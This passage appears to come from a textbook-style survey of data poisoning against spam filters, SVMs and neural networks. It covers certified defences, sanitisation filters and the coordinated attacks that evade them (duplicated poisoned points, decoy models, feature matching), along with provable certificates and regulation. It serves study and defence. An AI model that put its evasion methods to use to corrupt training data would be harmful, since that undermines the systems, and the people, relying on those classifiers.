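Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculate an upper limit on the damage any attack can do by adding examples that the filter accepts. They assume the attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones.

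The argument is the same as for the upper bounds on undefended classifiers, with the filter's accepted region in place of the feasible set. Leaving out the penalty on the weights,

loss after poisoning ≤ average clean loss of w + ε × largest loss of w on any accepted example.

This holds for every classifier w, so the defender looks for the w that makes the right-hand side smallest.

The one-feature example shows how the limit depends on the filter. It has 100 clean examples at −1 and +1, 30 poisoned ones, and an SVM with no offset and C = 1. The filter accepts examples labelled "negative" up to some position and applies the mirror-image rule to those labelled "positive".

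| Filter accepts negatives up to | Upper bound on the loss | Real effect of 30 negatives at that position |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | no errors |
| 1 | 0.6 | no errors |
| 4 | 1.3 | every clean example misclassified |

In the second row, the bound is much too pessimistic because it treats the loss on poisoned examples, which stays high after training, as possible loss on clean data. It is tight only when the classifier ends up fitting the poisoned examples.

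The search for the best w also produces an attack. In each round, the algorithm finds the accepted example on which the current classifier has the highest loss, then adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. The examples it finds form a poisoned set. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the total loss this set causes approaches the upper bound as the number of rounds grows. If that total is close to the bound, no attack could push it much higher.

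The resulting certificate is approximate because it assumes that the filter deletes too few clean examples to change the classifier much, and that training and test losses are close. Computing it requires the clean data, which a provider under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage.

They applied it to linear SVMs with two filters at once. One deletes examples too far from their class mean in any direction, and the other deletes those too far from it along the line joining the two class means. In the first experiments, the filters used the true class means, which no real provider knows exactly, so this is a test under ideal conditions.

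The defence worked on the images of 1 and 7 and on the photographs of dogs and fish. At a poisoning rate of 23 per cent, no attack tested raised the test error above 4 per cent, and the upper bounds on the error were 7 and 10 per cent. The paper's own attack did more damage than simple label flips or the step-by-step search from 2012, which seemed to get stuck at poor solutions.

The filters protected text far less well. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews labelled by whether the writer liked the film, a poisoning rate of 2.9 per cent raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Many of the 89,527 different words in the reviews are irrelevant to the writer's opinion. These words widen the region the filters accept without moving the classes further apart, which gives the attacker more room to place poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues also found the Enron mail much easier to attack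 than the images. For both text collections, the upper bound was well above the damage their attack did, partly because the bound ignores the fact that real messages need whole-number word counts.

### When the filter learns from poisoned data

A real provider has to calculate the class means from the data it wants to clean, and poisoned examples shift those means. Suppose that the clean negative examples lie at −1 and the filter accepts negatives within a distance of 3 from their mean. With the true mean, the attacker can go as far as 2. If the attacker adds p poisoned examples per clean negative, all at position R, the mean moves to (pR − 1)/(1 + p). The filter then accepts them as long as

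R ≤ 3(1 + p) − 1.

The limit is 2.09 with 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones in the class, hardly further than before, but it rises to 3.8 with 60 per 100. It rises because the poisoned examples help each other pass the filter.

With many features, the attacker can also rotate the line between the class means, which rotates the filter that measures distance along it. Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack on the images of 1 and 7 that puts nearly all its examples in one place, far outside the region the filter originally accepted.

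| Dataset | Error on clean data | Error at a 23% poisoning rate, true means | Error at a 23% poisoning rate, means from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

At poisoning rates up to 4.8 per cent, both datasets could still be certified with the poisoned means. This weakness therefore matters little on similar data if the provider can keep the attacker's share low. A small trusted sample might also help, since the provider could calculate the means from it alone.

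### Attacks built to pass five filters

The same team then took the attacker's side in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), whose journal version is Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021). They tested five filters, each of which learned what to reject from the poisoned training set and deleted 5 per cent of each class:

- The distance filter deletes examples far from their class mean.
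- The slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two means.
- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and deletes the examples that it fits worst.
- The subspace filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation, as PCA does, and deletes examples that deviate from them.
- The neighbour filter deletes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

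These five filters stopped every existing attack the team tried, but the new attacks got past all of them. At a poisoning rate of 2.9 per cent, the best attack raised a linear SVM's error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron mail and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB. Those are the errors with whichever filter worked best, when a single poisoned set had to get past all five.

Koh and colleagues rely mainly on placing many poisoned examples at the same point. They prove that if the accepted region for each class is convex, an attacker loses nothing by using only two distinct examples, one per class, and repeating them. In their Enron experiment, the attacker adds about 124 messages to a training set of 4,137. If half of these are copies of one message and half are copies of another, every poisoned message has dozens of neighbours at distance zero, so the neighbour filter does not flag any of them.

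Copies also weaken the other filters that adapt closely to the data. The subspace filter treats a direction as normal if enough examples vary along it. The loss filter's classifier tends to fit 62 identical messages, because fitting one fits them all, so their loss is low. Before the team concentrated the examples in this way, the loss and subspace filters kept the error on Enron to 11 per cent or less for one of the attacks.

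The distance and slab filters change little when someone adds 3 per cent more data, so the attacker can treat their limits as extra constraints and search for poisoned examples within them. The attacker can also plan for the loss filter by first choosing a target model, as in the model-targeted attack. Koh and colleagues call this target a decoy, and find one by training on the clean data plus mislabelled test messages. They then look for poisoned examples that the decoy fits well and that pull training towards it. If the attack succeeds, the trained classifier is close to the decoy, so the poisoned examples have low losses under it too.

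This two-part method is also fast. One of the decoy attacks reached an error of 17 per cent on Enron in 27 seconds, whereas following the slope of the test loss took 286 minutes.

A provider could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could presumably change a word or two in each copy and still keep them all close together. More broadly, these filters flag examples that are individually odd. That works for honest mistakes, which occur independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each one makes the others look normal.

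Heavier regularisation did not help the filters either. When the team varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9, against attacks designed for 0.09, a larger λ generally led to more errors under the distance filter. This is compatible with the stability bound, which is weak when messages have long feature vectors. A heavily penalised classifier can't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples well, and it gets some of the clean ones wrong.

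### Testing a defence before choosing it

These results suggest an order of work for a provider:

1. State the threat model, including the highest poisoning rate the attacker could plausibly reach.
2. For each candidate defence, design an attack that takes that defence into account.
3. Plot the error against the poisoning rate, from zero to somewhat beyond the expected maximum.
4. Choose a defence by comparing these curves, including the error at a rate of zero.

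A defence needs to be tested across a range of poisoning rates and against an attacker who knows it. On the images of 1 and 7, the filter based on class means is safe at a poisoning rate of 4.8 per cent but useless at 23 per cent, so a test at a single rate could be misleading in either direction. Curie's accuracy curve is almost flat up to 4.8 per cent, but it was measured against an attacker who did not know about Curie.

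Even so, the procedure can fail. In 2017 a careful provider might have tested the loss filter on Enron with the attack from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, then the strongest available. Even a slightly improved version of that attack raises the error to only 10 per cent. A year later, the same type of attack with decoys added reached 24 per cent against the same filter on the same dataset, so the provider's test would have measured the limits of the attack. An adaptive test can prove that a defence is weak, but a good result is convincing only when an upper bound on the damage any attack can do is close to it. Nobody has a bound that tight for these filters on data that resemble Enron or IMDB.

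### Training against a simulated attacker

A provider can also use adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker corrupts the data, the learner adjusts to the corrupted data, and the two steps repeat. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes this defence against both poisoning and backdoors. It argues that each earlier defence has at least one serious flaw, such as being easy to defeat with adaptive attacks or severely reducing performance on test data.

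Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) apply the idea to label flips in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their method, FLORAL, uses a kernel SVM. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of influential training examples, and the learner moves the SVM's multipliers a small step towards the best values for the altered labels, keeping the multipliers within their usual limits. They report that FLORAL stayed more accurate than several robust methods as the attacker flipped more labels, including when they combined it with a neural network.

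This training drops the 2011 correction's assumption that flips are random, but it assumes that the real attacker resembles the simulated one. If the simulated attacker only flips labels, the classifier isn't trained to withstand injected examples, which did the most damage on Enron. The provider also has to choose how many flips to simulate, because too few leave the classifier vulnerable and too many make it give too little weight to correct labels.

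### What filters are still good for

Filtering is still useful, even though attackers can get past the filters. At a poisoning rate of 2.9 per cent, the strongest attacks on an undefended SVM raised the error on Enron to 34.8 per cent, while attacks that got past the filters raised it to 24 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. Filters also stop crude attacks, and most real attackers may well be crude.

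The strong attacks also need a lot of information. When Koh and colleagues hid the test messages from the attacker, the best attack still caused 19.0 per cent error on Enron, down from 23.7. But the loss filter removed much of the damage when the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, or stopped training after one pass through the data. An attacker who doesn't know the training method has to leave a wider safety margin, which weakens the attack.

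Filters also do harm when nobody attacks. In the earlier training set, 95 spam messages lie at (1, 0) and five of a rarer kind lie at (−0.6, 0.8). A filter that deletes the 5 per cent of spam furthest from the class mean deletes exactly the five rare messages, and the classifier trained on the rest then lets all such spam through. A provider who tightens the filter to stop a determined attacker will lose more genuine examples of this sort, and most of the harm will fall on people who send or receive unusual mail.

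It may be easier to check where data come from. A provider can limit how many training messages any one account contributes, or keep new accounts out of the training set for a month. Such rules reduce the poisoning rate ε without requiring the provider to recognise a poisoned message, and the attacker's term in Steinhardt and colleagues' bound is proportional to ε. Like caps on network traffic, they work less well against an attacker who holds many accounts.

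### Guidance and law

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recommends combining these measures, and lists data sanitisation and robust training among the mitigations for poisoning. It also notes that ordinary performance monitoring can usually detect indiscriminate attacks, though the poisoned model may already be deployed by then.

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published *AI Data Security*, which places more emphasis on where data comes from. It advises organisations to track their data's provenance, verify files with hashes and digital signatures, and look for anomalies before training. Hashes and signatures can't show that the original file was free of poisoned data.

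Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not ordinary spam filtering. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15(5) doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how strong an attacker a system must withstand.

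## What can be guaranteed when part of the training data is hostile?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody has thought of. A mail provider might want a bound on the filter's overall error, such as a guarantee that it will misclassify at most 5 per cent of future mail if at most 1 per cent of its training messages are hostile. The provider might also want a certificate for one prediction, such as a guarantee that the filter will let a particular message through whichever 20 training labels an attacker flips. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) call the bound on overall error distributional and the certificate pointwise.

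A 5 per cent bound on overall error doesn't protect any particular message, so an attacker can still block a rival's bid if that bid is among the 5 per cent. A certificate for the bid guarantees that no attack of a stated size can change the filter's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Papers on certificates therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no such attack can change.

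Steinhardt and colleagues bound a model's overall loss under attacks that get past a filter, while the stability bound for SVMs certifies individual predictions.

### Fast learning under malicious noise

Kearns and Li's limit on the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the permitted error. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples tolerates nearly that much noise, but finding that rule takes far too long for linear classifiers with many features. Kearns and Li also gave a fast algorithm, but it tolerates a rate of only about ε/d, where d is the number of features. For a filter that uses 10,000 words as features and has a permitted error of 10 per cent, that is one hostile message in 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

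Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, traces how later researchers did better by assuming that the clean data are well behaved. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio assumed that clean examples come from a log-concave distribution that spreads equally in all directions. A log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution, has a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially, so few clean examples lie far out. The noise rate their algorithm tolerates shrinks with the cube of ε as ε falls, but only with the square of the logarithm of d as d grows. In 2017, Awasthi, Balcan and Long raised the tolerated rate to a constant multiple of ε, which matches the general limit up to a constant factor.

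Other researchers assumed a margin instead, meaning that no clean example lies within a distance γ of the true boundary. In 2011, Long and Servedio achieved tolerance to a corruption rate slightly above εγ, and showed that methods that minimise a convex loss can't tolerate more than a constant multiple of εγ under this assumption alone. In 2020, Talwar combined the two assumptions and proved that an ordinary SVM then tolerates a rate proportional to γ. Shen showed that, under the same assumptions, weighting the examples raises the tolerated rate to a constant.

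| Result | Assumption about the clean data | Tolerated noise rate, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | none | ε/d |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | one log-concave distribution | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | one log-concave distribution | ε |
| Long and Servedio | margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Talwar | margin γ and a mixture of log-concave groups | γ |
| Shen | margin γ and a mixture of log-concave groups | a constant |

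### Weights that limit the attacker's pull

During SVM training, each example with a positive hinge loss pulls the weight vector in the direction y·x, with a force equal to the length of x. A hostile example far from the others therefore has a strong pull. Shen's algorithm first gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to nearly the number of examples, and in every direction v the weighted average of (v·x)² must stay below a cap σ². It then minimises the hinge loss using these weights.

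Suppose that 1 per cent of the examples are hostile, and that the clean examples have an average square of 1 in some direction. Without weights, hostile examples at distance 100 pull with an average force of 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as all the clean examples could together. A cap of 2 on the weighted average square leaves about 1 for the attacker. At full weight the hostile examples would add 0.01 × 100² = 100, so their weight must fall to about 0.01, which reduces their pull to about 0.01. The attacker does best at distance 10, where the examples keep their full weight and pull with a force of 0.1. In general, an attacker who supplies a share η of the examples can't pull harder than σ√η, wherever they put them.

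The clean data must then outweigh this pull. Suppose that training ends with a classifier that gets some clean message wrong. Under Shen's assumptions, nearly every clean message has many clean neighbours with almost the same score, which together make up a share ρ of the data. These neighbours also have positive hinge losses, and each pulls towards the correct classifier with a force of at least γ. At the minimum of the loss all pulls cancel, which is impossible if ργ is greater than σ√η. Shen also assumes that the centres of the clean groups lie within 2γ of the origin, so σ can be a fixed multiple of γ. Then γ drops out of the condition, and what remains is a fixed limit on η. (This is a sketch, and the full proof also has to show that the clean neighbours keep most of their weight.)

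Shen's constant noise rate doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε), which goes to zero with ε, because Shen's theorem excludes the kind of data their proof needs. Their proof relies on a rare kind of clean message, with a share of about ε, on which the attacker can supply as many false labels as there are true ones. Shen's theorem assumes that the clean examples form at most 64 groups of equal size, all clear of the boundary, so an attacker with a tiny share of the data can't outnumber the honest examples in any group.

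These assumptions are very strong. The theorem covers noise rates only up to 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion, though Shen made little effort to improve this constant. For an error of 10 per cent, the clean examples must also stay at least 48 within-group standard deviations from the boundary. In MNIST 6–9, one of the most robust datasets in Suya and colleagues' tests, the means of the two classes are only 6.9 standard deviations apart. The theorem shows what a fast algorithm can achieve in principle, but no provider could rely on it for real mail.

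*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) extends the result to classifiers that use only s of the d features. The number of training examples needed grows with s² and a power of log d, rather than with d. The theorem tolerates a malicious noise rate of 2⁻²⁸, and Zeng and Shen think a more careful proof could reach 1/(512k²) for k groups. With two groups that would be about 0.05 per cent, which could at least matter in practice.

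### Removing examples with unusual gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) take a related approach in *Sever*, but look at each example's gradient instead of its features. The gradient is the slope of an example's loss with respect to the weights, and so measures how hard the example pulls and in which direction. Sever repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Calculate each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
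3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Remove the examples whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction, and train again.

A small group of hostile examples can move the model a long way only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, which increases the variation among gradients in that direction. Many copies of one poisoned message can pass a filter that compares neighbours, but their gradients all point the same way. In an SVM, the hinge loss gives reserve points a gradient of zero, so Sever doesn't penalise them for unusual features alone.

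Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever with an SVM on the Enron mail. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the error was 7.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for the alternatives they tried. The attack still more than doubled the error, which was 3 per cent without poisoning.

Sever's guarantee comes from its proof, not from the test result, and covers the loss of the trained model. The proof assumes that the gradients of the clean examples have limited variance in every direction. Under that assumption, the remaining error grows with the square root of the poisoning rate, for the same reason that the attacker's pull on Shen's classifier is at most σ√η. Levine and Feizi point out that such a result depends on the distribution of the clean data and doesn't guarantee the model's prediction on any particular input.

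### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi's method certifies individual predictions and assumes almost nothing about the data. The provider splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the total by k, and use the remainder as the part number. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

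Suppose 100 filters vote on a message, 70 for "legitimate" and 30 for "spam", and ties go to "legitimate". If 20 filters change sides, the vote is 50 to 50 and the message still gets through. The attacker has to change 21 votes, so adding or removing any 20 training messages can't change the outcome. Flipping 20 labels can't change it either, as long as the assignment rule ignores labels. If the rule uses them, a message with a flipped label may move from one part to another and affect two votes.

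The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the assignment rule and aims each poisoned message at a chosen part, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned message changes a vote. It does require training to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. For neural networks, Levine and Feizi ensure this by fixing the order of the examples and the random starting point.

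The provider can compute the certificate without clean data. Suppose it computes a certificate of 20 on the data it received, and the attacker added 15 messages. The clean training set differs from the received one by only 15 removals, so training on it would have produced the same answer. The provider still needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned messages, which no certificate supplies.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers at most half as many poisoned examples as there are models. To guarantee any classification against the 101 messages of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a provider would need at least 202 filters, each trained on about 50 messages.

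On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set with 50,000 small colour photographs for training, they certified at least half against nine, or 0.02 per cent of the training set. Certificates are larger when the attacker can only flip labels, because each model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part. At least half of the test images were certified against over 600 flips on MNIST, where accuracy stayed above 93 per cent, and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

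*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a reason why splitting the data may be close to the best possible defence. It conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If a filter needs 500 messages and the provider has 100,000, the limit is around 200. Partition voting with 200 parts of 500 messages can guarantee correct handling with up to 100 poisoned messages, half the limit. The paper shows that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if the conjecture is true and the models use the most data-efficient learner available.

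Improving a certificate by a constant factor can still matter a great deal. The certificate of 20 assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a filter's vote. If every filter needs at least 3 flips, changing 21 votes takes at least 63 flips, and the certificate rises to 62. To claim the higher certificate, the provider needs to know how many flips each filter can withstand on its own.

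### A vote over random labels

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues protect a classifier against an attacker's label flips by adding random ones. A provider could flip each training label with probability q, train a filter, repeat this many times, and take the majority answer. A few of the attacker's flips only slightly change how often each noisy set of labels occurs, so they can't overturn a clear majority.

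With two classes, if the minority answer has probability p, the majority answer can't change as long as the number of chosen flips is at most

ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 1 per cent, this gives 4 flips at q = 0.3, 19 at q = 0.4 and 80 at q = 0.45. But with noisier labels the filters agree less often and make more mistakes, so a provider who increases q usually increases p too.

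Training thousands of filters would take a lot of computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate a bound on p directly. They can first learn features from the unlabelled data, since the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi report that the method's accuracy on MNIST was below 60 per cent even without an attack, and that it couldn't certify most test images against 200 label flips.

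### Exact certificates for kernel SVMs

Voting methods treat the model as a black box and may greatly underestimate its robustness. For a kernel SVM, one can instead try to compute the exact minimum number of label flips that would change a prediction. The attacker chooses the labels and training then sets the multipliers α, so this is the same two-level problem that the 2012 attack solved approximately. A good solution is enough for an attack but not for a certificate, which must prove that no better solution exists.

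*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem exactly for SVMs without an offset. Its method, LabelCert, replaces training with the conditions a trained SVM must satisfy. Yes-or-no variables record whether each training example is a reserve point, a margin support vector or an error support vector, and whether the attacker has flipped its label.

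The unknown label and the unknown multiplier α still appear as a product, which makes the problem nonlinear. Since a label can only be +1 or −1, a few linear inequalities can replace the product with a new variable that equals α when the label is +1 and −α when it is −1. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver looks for the label flips that push the prediction furthest towards the other class. If the score still keeps its sign, the prediction is safe.

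This reformulation is exact, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of labelled examples. With three kinds of point and two labels for each, even 20 examples allow 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Solvers can exclude most of these without checking each one, but LabelCert still only works for up to a few hundred labelled examples.

Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore tested LabelCert on tasks with few labels. One task was to sort scientific papers into two subjects, given the citations between them and ten labelled papers for each subject. The models were graph neural networks, which use the links between items and the items' own features. With four of the 20 labels flipped, LabelCert couldn't certify any of these networks' predictions.

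That result describes targeted attacks, each with its own set of flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, which counts how many predictions stay the same under the worst single set of flips. For one standard network, the worst single flip left 86 per cent of predictions unchanged, the worst two left 56 per cent, and the worst three left 47 per cent. With four flips, over 40 per cent stayed unchanged for every network they compared. Like a bound on overall error, a collective certificate limits the total number of changed answers, but it applies only to one fixed set of test inputs.

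*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) deals with changes to features instead. Its method, QPCert, assumes that the attacker can move certain training examples by at most a distance δ and can't change labels. It also covers backdoor attacks that change the test input by no more than δ. QPCert again uses the SVM's optimality conditions and a mixed-integer programme, but the attacker now changes the kernel values, which can vary continuously.

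QPCert handles this by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each kernel value and letting the values vary independently within those limits. No real attacker has that much freedom, because moving one example changes its similarity to all the others. QPCert's certificates are therefore valid but not exact, and a prediction that it can't certify may still be safe. Gosch and colleagues found that the certificates were close to the damage of real attacks for small δ, but much looser for large δ.

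### When the worst flips are easy to find

For label flips, the hard part of the calculation disappears if C is small enough. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, prove that in an SVM without an offset, every multiplier equals C whatever the labels are, provided that

C × (largest value of Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| for any training example i) ≤ 1.

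ScaLabelCert applies to the heavily regularised case, in which an SVM compares class means. With 1,000 examples and an RBF kernel, C = 0.001 is always small enough. The classifier then predicts the sign of Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x), the sum of the training labels weighted by each example's similarity to x. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution, so the attacker's best strategy is to start with the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. The prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than half of the original total. ScaLabelCert therefore needs little more than sorting the contributions.

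The earlier training set of 200 messages, which includes five of a rare kind of spam at (−0.6, 0.8), shows the advantages and drawbacks. For a new message at (1, 0), the other 195 training messages contribute 1 each towards "spam" and the five rare ones contribute −0.6 each, for a total of 192. The attacker needs 97 flips, just over half of that total, to change the classification, so the certificate is 96 flips out of 200. But the filter classifies the rare spam as legitimate, and the same calculation certifies this mistake against 93 flips.

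On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive for the values of C that the theorem allows. On other data, the accuracy lost by using a small C depends on how much of the fine detail matters.

With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert is still exact for a single model. It also works for kernel regression, which fits the labels as numbers by least squares. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the labels for any strength of regularisation, so the theorem's limit on C isn't needed. However, the calculation requires the similarity of every pair of training examples, which is 2.5 billion values for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

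### Very wide networks behave like kernel machines

These papers mention neural networks in their titles because of a result about very wide networks. For any network, one can define the similarity of two inputs by asking how a small change in the weights would affect the network's output on each. If the same changes raise or lower both outputs together, the inputs are similar. Formally, the neural tangent kernel is

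K(x, z) = average of ∇f(x)·∇f(z) over random starting weights,

where ∇f(x) is the slope of the network's output on x with respect to all its weights.

This similarity changes during training in an ordinary network but hardly changes in a very wide one, because each weight has to move only a tiny distance to fit the data. The wide network therefore acts like a linear classifier on the fixed features ∇f(x). In the limit of infinite width, a network trained to minimise hinge loss plus a penalty on the last layer's weights gives the same answers as an SVM with this kernel and no offset, so a certificate for the SVM also applies to the network. With a squared loss, the SVM's counterpart is kernel regression.

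If the narrowest layer of a finite network has w units, the network's outputs differ from the SVM's by at most a multiple of ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches one as w grows. This expression is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, so making a network a thousand times wider shrinks it by a factor of only about 16. The certificate may not hold for a network of normal width.

### Ten models instead of a thousand

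Mohgaonkar and colleagues combine exact certificates with partition voting in a method called EnsembleCert. It calculates how many flips it takes to switch each model's vote to each other class, then finds the fewest total flips that would change the outcome. In the vote of 70 to 30, suppose 15 of the 70 filters in the majority each change their vote after one flip and the other 55 need five. The attacker changes those 15 and six of the others, using 15 + 6 × 5 = 45 flips, so the certificate is 44 flips.

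On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with ten strongly regularised models certified a median of 219 flips over the correctly classified test images. Splitting the same data among 1,000 models gave a median of 173, and with that many models the older calculation certifies just as many. The paper reports an improvement of up to 26.5 per cent. Each of the 1,000 models has only about 50 labelled images, and the results suggest that one flip is often enough to change its vote. Each of the ten models has 5,000 images, and its vote is much harder to change.

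Both sides of this comparison use kernel regression that stands in for an infinitely wide network. The comparison leaves out the best earlier result, from Levine and Feizi, whose neural networks had already withstood over 300 flips on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The advantage of using few models also depends on regularisation. With weak regularisation, where a few flips can change even a model trained on many examples, certificates grew almost in proportion to the number of models.

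The network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it can only compute a linear function of its inputs. Those inputs come from an ordinary network that had learned to describe images without using labels. The certificate therefore covers a linear classifier on top of learned features, and it assumes nobody has tampered with the images from which those features came.

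Voting may even make a robust model weaker. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on parts of it. On MNIST 1–7, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 per cent at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

### Assumptions and costs

The guarantees differ in what they let the attacker change, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

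| Method | What the attacker may change | Main assumption | Main cost | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen's weighted hinge loss | features and labels of a tiny share of examples | well-separated, log-concave groups | very large training sets | which inputs the remaining errors affect |
| Sever | features and labels of a small share of examples | limited variance of clean gradients | repeated training | which inputs the remaining errors affect |
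| Partition voting | a stated number of added or removed examples | deterministic training | accuracy, and many models to train | inputs on which the vote is close |
| Smoothing over labels | a stated number of labels | linear classifier | accuracy | injected examples |
| LabelCert | a stated number of labels | SVM without an offset | time that can grow exponentially | injected examples, large training sets |
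| QPCert | features, within a distance δ | SVM without an offset | time that can grow exponentially | label flips, large changes to features |
| ScaLabelCert | a stated number of labels | very small C, or kernel regression | fine detail, or a large kernel matrix | injected examples |

For a spam filter, the most relevant attacker can insert whole messages with freely chosen words. Only the first three methods cover this attacker, and of these only partition voting gives a certificate for a single message. Label certificates suit data labelled by paid crowd workers. But a hostile group that labels a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could flip up to 5,000 labels, far more than any certificate here covers on that dataset, so whoever buys the labels would still have to limit how many one group can supply.

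## Does the threat extend to neural networks trained on data from the web?

The last layer of a typical neural network is a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numerical features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these features. How much of the research on linear and kernel classifiers applies to a network depends largely on whether the earlier layers stay fixed or are also trained on the poisoned data.

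### A linear classifier on borrowed features

Many developers have too few labelled examples to train a whole network, so they take one that someone else has pretrained on a large dataset, freeze it, and train only a new last layer on their own examples. The frozen network then serves as the feature map φ in a kernel method. Training the last layer is again a convex problem, and results such as the stability bound for an SVM without an offset still hold. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the pretrained network.

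Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured the damage on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added 1,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 2.9 per cent. The attacker knew the training data, the frozen network and the training procedure. They tested one network that had learned its features from CIFAR-10 itself, without labels, and a larger one that had learned them from ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

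| Attack | Error with features from CIFAR-10 | Error with features from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 39.8% | 46.3% |
| Gradient cancelling, images kept close to real ones | 12.8% | 11.4% |
| Feature matching, stricter limit on changes | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| Feature matching, looser limit on changes | 22.8% | 40.4% |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 46.9% | 50.0% |

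In gradient cancelling, the attacker starts with target weights that classify badly and searches for poisoned images whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at these weights, so that training can settle there. Without limits on the pixels, the resulting images look like noise and have values about 100 times larger than normal, so a simple range check would catch them. When the attacker has to keep the images close to real ones, most of the damage disappears.

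Feature matching recovers much of the attack's effect. The attacker first works out which features would do the most harm, then searches for an ordinary-looking image that the frozen network maps to similar features. Each image keeps the label of the real photograph it started from. The poisoned images are not perfectly disguised, since about a tenth of them in the ImageNet experiment still had unusually large values.

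In the last row of the table, the attacker submits features directly. Nobody can do this in practice, just as a spammer can't choose a point φ(x) in a kernel's expanded space, but the row shows how much protection the developer gets from the attacker having to supply actual images. With the ImageNet features and the looser limit, that protection is only about ten percentage points.

The ImageNet features gave the lower error on clean data but the higher error under most of the attacks. The two networks also differed in architecture, number of features and input image size, any of which could have helped the attacker, so this result doesn't show that borrowing features from another dataset is dangerous in itself.

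### Networks that learn their own features

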